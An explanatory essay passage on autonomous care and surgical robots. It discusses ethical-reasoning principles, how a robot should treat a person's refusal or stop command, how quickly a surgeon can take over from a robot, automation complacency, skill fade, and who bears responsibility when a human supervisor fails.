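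This is a promising way to stop a robot from being too passive, but it doesn't guarantee progress. The robot picks the best action for the moment roughly ten times a second, and nothing prevents it from switching back and forth between two actions and finishing neither.

Anderson and Anderson also intend the principle to put actions in a consistent order, but the simplified rule does not. For example, three actions might have the same autonomy score but score −1, 0 and 1 on harm. The rule ranks the first and second equally, and the second and third equally, but it ranks the third above the first. A sorting program that compared only neighbours in the list could therefore leave the most harmful action at the top. Adding more cases might remove this fault, but the designers would have to check.

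### What critics say about it

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The test also gave the program the facts of each case, whereas a robot in a care home would have to work out for itself whether a silent resident had refused, misheard or fallen asleep.

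*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) makes the related criticism that the case studies for several such systems either use very simple methods to interpret the situation or supply the information ready-made. It also points out that the eldercare robot's duties differ greatly in kind. Readiness depends mostly on battery charge, which a robot can measure, while "good" is far more abstract. A robot that scores both on the same scale of small whole numbers may look more precise than it is.

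van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, question whether anyone should build machines with moral reasoning at all. One of their arguments is that if the aim is to prevent harm, then the subject is safety, and engineers can deal with it without calling the machine moral. The Andersons and six others replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). The Andersons answer that ethics includes doing the best thing available as well as avoiding harm, and that humans should stay involved where people do not agree on what is right.

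Their co-author Fabio Fossa objects that machines programmed to freeze whenever a situation calls for a moral judgement would no longer work autonomously and would lose their appeal. Another co-author, Ben Byford, warns that a robot with only safety features may do nothing in situations that are ambiguous or that its programmers did not foresee. Both are right about the risk, but moral reasoning is not the only remedy. A medication robot could follow a fixed rule to alert a nurse after a second missed dose, and staff would find that rule much easier to check than a learned principle.

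Nobody has shown that the Andersons' approach works better than such a rule in a real care home. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports simulated and physical versions of the approach. A year later Alan Winfield, another co-author of the reply, wrote that robots with explicit ethical reasoning existed only as a few laboratory prototypes.

### An obstacle is not a refusal

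A robot's planner can treat a parked trolley and a resident who says "no" the same way, as reasons the task is not advancing. The robot may work around an obstacle, but a refusal or a stop command ends or suspends the task.

| What happens | What the robot may do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| A trolley blocks the corridor | Go round it, wait, take another route or ask someone to move it | Push it without knowing what is on it |
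| A person is standing in the way | Ask them to let it pass, wait, or take another route | Edge forward until they move |
| A patient says "later" | Suspend the task and return at an agreed time | Ask again every minute |
| A patient refuses | End the task and tell the staff responsible | Treat the refusal as a failed attempt and retry |
| Anyone says "stop" | Go to a safe state and wait for an authorised person | Restart once the person has walked away |

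Many of the methods that keep a robot from getting stuck are unsuitable when a person refuses. A robot can reasonably retry a lift three times, but asking a frail person the same question three times puts pressure on them. Waiting to see whether a signal persists filters out false alarms, but a robot should obey the first "stop", because obeying unnecessarily usually does little harm compared with ignoring someone who meant it. Obeying may still involve movement, such as lowering a patient back into a chair if they say "stop" halfway up.

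People in care homes differ slightly on how a robot should balance encouraging residents with respecting their decisions. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked several groups about a robot that reminds residents to attend therapy. All of them wanted it to respect a resident's decision, and one participant said that "ultimately the human decides". But every group except the residents stressed that the robot should first try to motivate the resident. The residents cared more about having a say in which of the robot's services they used. It seems a fair compromise for the robot to encourage a resident once and give a reason, provided the resident can switch off the encouragement too.

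The robot may also fail to notice a refusal. One resident in the study was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. People like this may go along with a robot they would rather send away, so their silence is weak evidence of consent. *Monitoring the Mental State of Cooperativeness for Guiding an Elderly Person* (2021), on a robot that helps people stand up, warns that designers usually assume the person and the robot share a goal. In elder care, the person may not accept the robot's help or cooperate. If someone stiffens or leans back as the robot starts to lift, the robot should treat this as a possible refusal and check with them. A controller could easily register the resistance as extra load and pull harder.

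A robot should not override a person's refusal just because it is dangerous. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) argues against making physical safety the only goal, since a straitjacket in a padded room would keep a person safe. A carer should not leap on an older person who opens a drawer of kitchen knives, although restraint might be right if that person had severe suicidal tendencies. A robot is badly placed to tell these cases apart. It can make sure the person knows the risk, as Dennis and Fisher suggest for someone who smokes at home, and it can tell a nurse.

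The case for overriding a user is stronger when other people are in danger. Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, but locks the user out and returns to autonomous mode if they are about to hit someone. Braking is easy to justify here, but driving on afterwards is not, because the danger is over and the user has not agreed to go.

Designers should also write the progress property so that a refusal counts as a proper end to the task, as long as the robot has told the nurse. If a medication robot's task is complete only when the patient has swallowed the pill, every refusal is a failure, and a manufacturer that trains or tunes the robot to raise its completion rate will end up with one that pesters people. The hospital should also count refusals separately, because a sudden rise might mean that patients have started to dislike the robot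 or that it has started to mishear them.

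## Can a person take over in time?

Several of the fallbacks described earlier end with a surgeon, nurse or carer taking control, which helps only if that person can act before the patient is harmed. *STITCH* (2024), on a robot that sews sutures, assumes a surgeon who is "ready to take over at a moment's notice". Many designers of surgical robots assume this, but few have timed a surgeon to check.

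### Stopping a robot and replacing it

To take over, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. Together, these steps have to take less time than the problem takes to cause harm. The table gives invented but plausible times for a surgeon supervising a robot that is cutting out a kidney tumour.

| Part of the handover | To stop the robot | To continue the cut by hand |
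|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 s | 1 s |
| Understand | 0.3 s | 4 s |
| Decide | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Act | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| **Total** | **2 s** | **12 s** |

Stopping the robot is much faster than taking over from it, because the surgeon only needs to know that something is wrong. To continue the cut, the surgeon also has to work out where the tumour is and get an instrument to it.

According to *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), driving researchers measure how quickly a driver takes over separately from how well. Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first manual input, so a driver who grabs the wheel within a second and swerves into the next lane still has a fast takeover time. Similarly, a surgeon's first touch of the controls would be weak evidence that the patient was safe.

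### Three seconds beside a tumour

The kidney robot is limited to 2 millimetres per second and is meant to keep its needle 6 millimetres from the tumour. If the needle turns straight towards the tumour, the supervisor has about 3 seconds to respond. Kilmer and colleagues calculated this time from the speed and the distance rather than measuring how quickly supervisors react.

The time available depends on the margin *m*, the speed *v* and any warning *w* that the supervisor gets before the needle leaves its path:

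time available = *w* + *m*/*v*

A designer can therefore gain time by slowing the robot, widening the margin or warning the supervisor earlier.

| Time the supervisor needs | Top speed with a 6 mm margin | Margin needed at 2 mm/s | Warning needed if neither changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 mm/s | 4 mm | None |
| 3 s | 2 mm/s | 6 mm | None |
| 6 s | 1 mm/s | 12 mm | 3 s |
| 12 s | 0.5 mm/s | 24 mm | 9 s |

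Each change has a drawback. Cutting at 0.5 millimetres per second would take four times as long, usually with the kidney's blood supply clamped. A 24-millimetre margin around a 3-centimetre tumour would mean removing a lump nearly 8 centimetres across, which is wider than most kidneys. Nine seconds of warning would be ideal, but the best of the surgical monitors described earlier raised its alarm about a second after a failure began, which would use up a third of the 3 seconds available.

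Even the 3-second figure is optimistic, because the needle could cross the narrowest part of the margin in about 1.1 seconds on average. In tests against CT scans, the robot's network also misjudged the position of the intended margin by an average of 2 millimetres.

An average reaction time is also a poor basis for a safety limit, because the slow reactions are the ones that injure patients. Suppose a supervisor's stopping times have a median of 2 seconds and the long tail typical of reaction times (a log-normal distribution with *σ* = 0.5). About 21% of stops would then take more than 3 seconds. For all but 1% of stops to come in time, the robot would have to allow the supervisor 6.4 seconds, which means cutting at less than 1 millimetre per second.

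All these calculations assume that the supervisor can see when something is wrong. During the deep cuts, healthy tissue hides the tumour, and the supervisor sees only the position estimated by the robot's own network. If the estimate is wrong, the needle can enter the tumour while the display shows a perfect cut. A gradual drift is also hard to see. A needle that strayed by 10 degrees would take about 17 seconds to cross the margin, but the supervisor might not notice in that time.

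The comparison version of the robot took only one image, at the start. Its supervisor stopped it when its two tools came visibly too close together, but nobody stopped the needle in the three operations where it cut into the tumour, which was a hidden danger. The researchers may have been more willing to let a comparison method fail than they would be with a patient.

A robot that detects its own problem should therefore stop before calling for help. The kidney robot's arms can stop almost instantly, and if the needle's current also switched off, the surgeon could spend a minute studying the image. The 12 seconds still matter when stopping does not make the patient safe, for instance when an artery is bleeding.

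### What researchers have timed

Published timings of surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot are hard to find. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in a handover, but notes that studies of surgical automation rarely assess handovers. In anaesthesia, *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* reports that work on automated systems has concentrated on keeping patients at a steady level, with minimal attention to switching between automatic and manual modes. Researchers have tested handovers at a da Vinci console, but their participants were driving a simulated car.

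The closest physical comparison may be an industrial robot that tightens bolts. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator stopped the robot and took control through a device that let them feel the forces on the tool. Across 20 trials, taking control took 3 to 10 seconds from when the robot stopped, not counting the time to notice a problem. A needle moving at 2 millimetres per second would travel 6 to 20 millimetres in that time, which is another reason to stop the robot before anyone takes over.

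Takeovers have been studied far more in driving. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when asked to do so in non-emergency conditions. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes an experiment where the automation switched off without warning, and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane. Explicit requests to take over worked better, especially when they combined signals such as sound and light. An early warning to start watching the road also helped.

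These driving results are only an analogy for surgery. The times may be longer than a surgeon would need, because a surgeon supervising a robot is probably watching the operation, while many of the drivers were free to do something else. They may also be too short, because a driver's hands are already near a familiar wheel and braking is usually a reasonable first response. A surgeon may have to change instruments and then work out how far the robot got with a cut that nobody can see.

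The two kinds of handover also need separate tests. Thompson and colleagues point out that a person who decides when to intervene has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. If the robot asks for help, the person has less of this work but depends on the robot to detect its own problem. Empleo and colleagues favour letting both the robot's uncertainty and the stage of the task trigger the handover. A hospital would want to know how quickly its surgeons respond to a request for help, and how often they notice a fault when the robot makes no request.

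### Why a reliable robot is harder to supervise

A robot that fails often keeps its supervisor alert. Suppose a better one fails once in 500 operations, and a surgeon supervises 100 operations a year. On average, the surgeon will see one failure every five years. Staying attentive is hard when the robot almost never needs help, and each uneventful operation gives the surgeon a reason to trust it a little more.

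*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models inattention mathematically. In simplified form, the person takes over when the expected cost of leaving the robot in control exceeds the expected cost of human control by more than *H*/*p*. *H* reflects the cost of switching, and *p* is how readily the person overrides the robot. If *H* is 10, an attentive supervisor with a *p* of 0.8 intervenes when the difference reaches 12.5. A supervisor with a *p* of 0.1 waits until it reaches 100, and the patient may be hurt before then.

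Röttger, Schulze-Kissing and Manzey surveyed 213 German surgeons about navigation systems, which display an instrument's position on the patient's scans. About a fifth showed some signs of relying too much on these systems, even though this kind of automation does very little.

Researchers in Berlin and Leipzig then tested a more active system, which stopped the drill automatically near critical structures. Fourteen medical students and recent graduates removed bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, with and without the system. With it, they caused fewer injuries, but they took longer, had less attention to spare for a second task and were less aware of the state of the operation. None had to take over after a failure, so the experiment doesn't show how reduced awareness would affect a handover.

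Automating a side task may be harmless. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* cites an earlier experiment in which anaesthetists stayed just as vigilant when a machine or an assistant kept the records. The same may not be true of automating surgery, because cutting forces a surgeon to look at the patient, while record keeping draws attention away.

A more reliable robot can still be safer overall when its supervisor becomes less vigilant. Suppose one robot makes 20 dangerous errors in 1,000 operations, and its supervisor catches 95% of them, leaving one. A better robot makes only 2, and its bored supervisor catches 70%, leaving an average of 0.6. The better robot is safer as long as its supervisor catches more than 50% of its errors, but assuming that the catch rate stays at 95% would overstate its safety.

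### Does manual skill fade?

A surgeon who notices the problem in time still has to be able to do the operation. The best-known recent evidence that clinicians may lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

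The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have missed more. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a change of habit, such as waiting for the software to point things out. Because the doctors were still handling the instrument themselves, the study provides no direct evidence about manual dexterity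 or robots.

The Berlin and Leipzig researchers found no such loss in a second experiment. They trained 21 medical students to do the ear operation, some with the automatic stop and some without, and found no significant difference in how well the students learned to do it by hand. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the students still did all the drilling themselves.

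If a robot did the drilling, a trainee might never learn the operation properly. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* warns that lost skill is most dangerous when failures are infrequent, because surgeons then get the least practice. The obvious remedy is for surgeons to keep doing some operations by hand. A hospital could set a yearly minimum, though nobody knows what it should be.

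### What the robot should tell the surgeon

A surgeon who takes over needs to know the robot's state, the last step it completed, why it stopped, and how much time is left. A display on the kidney robot might read:

- Arms stopped. Needle out of the tissue, current off. Gripper still holding the tumour.
- Cut 6 of 10 complete. Cut 7 not started.
- Reason: vacuum pressure is falling, and the gripper may lose its hold.
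- Kidney clamped for 14 minutes. Support the tumour within 20 seconds.

The robot should also announce the most urgent item aloud so that the surgeon can keep looking at the kidney. The message should separate what the robot has measured from what it has inferred. "Vacuum pressure is falling" is a sensor reading, but "the tumour margin is intact" would be a guess from the same network that may have caused the problem.

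The surgeon and the robot also need to agree on who has control. Pilots do this aloud. One says "I have control" and the other confirms it. Without this step, the surgeon and the robot might both move, or each might wait for the other. In the authority-switching model, the person can override the robot without its agreement, but control returns to the robot only when both agree. That seems right for surgery, because a robot that resumed by itself could catch the surgeon's hands in the wound.

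Teams can shorten a handover by rehearsing it. They could practise on phantoms, with an instructor triggering faults at unexpected moments and timing each response. If the team knows when the gripper will fail, the exercise tests whether they remember the procedure but not whether they notice the fault.

Planned pauses might also help restore awareness during a long operation. *The second "time-out"* recommends an extra safety check partway through long robotic operations, partly because a surgeon sitting comfortably at a console can lose track of time. The supervisor of an autonomous robot could use the pause to state the current and next steps before letting the robot continue.

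### Supervising from another building

Medical technology companies are preparing for surgeons to operate on patients who are often hundreds of miles away (Kelly, 2026, *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*). A surgeon could supervise an autonomous robot over the same kind of remote connection.

Delay is a smaller problem for stopping a slow robot than for controlling it by hand. At 2 millimetres per second, a delay of 200 milliseconds lets the needle travel another 0.4 millimetres, far less than it travels while the surgeon reacts. Once the surgeon takes over, the delay affects every movement. According to *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025), a delay below 200 milliseconds is ideal for remote surgery, but even 50 milliseconds can affect performance.

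*Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery* shows how delay slows operators. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, they took about a minute to complete a practice task. With 500 milliseconds, they took 82 to 96 seconds. With 700, they took 157 seconds in the first session but about 100 in later ones. These numbers come from very few runs, but the improvement with practice matters because a remote surgeon who takes over once a year will perform as in a first session every time, unless the hospital arranges regular practice with a realistic delay.

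If the connection is lost, the supervisor cannot intervene, so the robot needs a fallback that works locally. It might pause after a fraction of a second without a signal, switch off the current and withdraw the needle if the gap continues, and alert the staff in the room. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any commands queued during the gap, because the tissue may have moved since the surgeon gave them.

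Someone at the bedside also has to be able to finish the operation or at least control bleeding. This limits how much a hospital can save on staff, as the makers of Sedasys found when the FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be available. Patients may insist on having a person there anyway. All those interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work.

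### One person and several robots

One person may supervise up to three Aletta blood-drawing robots. Such arrangements quickly become strained. Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs a person for one. In theory, one person could look after ten of these robots, but only if no two needed help at the same time.

Several robots may need help at the same time. If their calls are independent, then when one of three robots calls, there is roughly a 19% chance that at least one of the others needs help too. With ten robots, the chance is about 61%. A short queue is an inconvenience if the robot has withdrawn its needle and is waiting beside a seated patient. But a surgeon supervising two operations could not accept even a small chance of two arteries bleeding at once.

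A faulty update or a network failure could also stop all ten robots within a minute, and the supervisor would then have to choose which patient to help first. Hospitals should therefore staff for the worst moment they can reasonably expect, not for the average number of calls.

The supervisor also has to remember ten situations instead of one. They need more time to understand the problem when switching to an unfamiliar patient, so a handover that takes 12 seconds with one robot may take a minute with several.

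### Is the supervisor a safeguard or a scapegoat?

People who want a human supervisor argue that no designer can foresee every case, and that an experienced surgeon can make sense of a situation that was not in any training data. The experiments partly support this view. The kidney robot's supervisor rejected 20 plans, usually because the robot had misread the image. In Thompson and colleagues' tests with a tissue-pulling robot, the success rate doubled when a person finished the task after an alarm.

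Critics reply that a supervisor can be formally responsible without real control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a supervisor to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash, because the supervisor takes the blame and so protects the technology and its maker.

The critics' standard example is the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an Uber test car in Arizona while pushing a bicycle across the street. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software did not classify her correctly and did not alert the operator in time. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The operator could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had assigned her alone to monitor a car that rarely needed her, and people are bad at that kind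 of monitoring.

Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, argue that as surgical robots become more autonomous, it becomes less clear whether the surgeon, the staff, the hospital or the manufacturer is responsible for an injury. They propose standard terms that would settle this in advance, modelled on the trade rules that fix when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. Such terms would make responsibility clearer but not necessarily fairer, because a manufacturer with a strong bargaining position could assign every error to the supervising surgeon.

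The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of supervision. In both experiments, the robot waited while a person thought, whereas the critics mostly worry about people who have to catch a fault while the machine is moving. A surgeon who approves a cutting plan has real control over it, provided the display shows what matters, but has very little control when watching for a wrong turn with 1.1 seconds to respond.

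An experiment could measure how much control supervisors have. Researchers would ask surgeons to supervise a robot operating on phantoms through many uneventful hours, and then introduce faults without warning. They would compare the surgeons alone, an automatic stop alone, and both together. The case for supervision would be strong if the surgeons prevented many injuries that the automatic stop missed. If adding them made no difference, their main role would be to take the blame for injuries.

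Researchers would have to test surgeons with artificial faults. If a surgeon caught 29 faults out of 29, researchers could rule out a miss rate above 10%, but a robot that fails once in 500 operations would need about 14,500 operations to produce that many faults on its own. The results should be reported separately for hidden and visible faults, and for early and late in a shift.

Investigators could also learn from real accidents by asking how much time the supervisor had to respond, what the display showed, and how long other surgeons took to respond to the same recording without being told the outcome. If most of them would also have been too late, the hospital and the manufacturer should not treat the accident as the supervisor's mistake.
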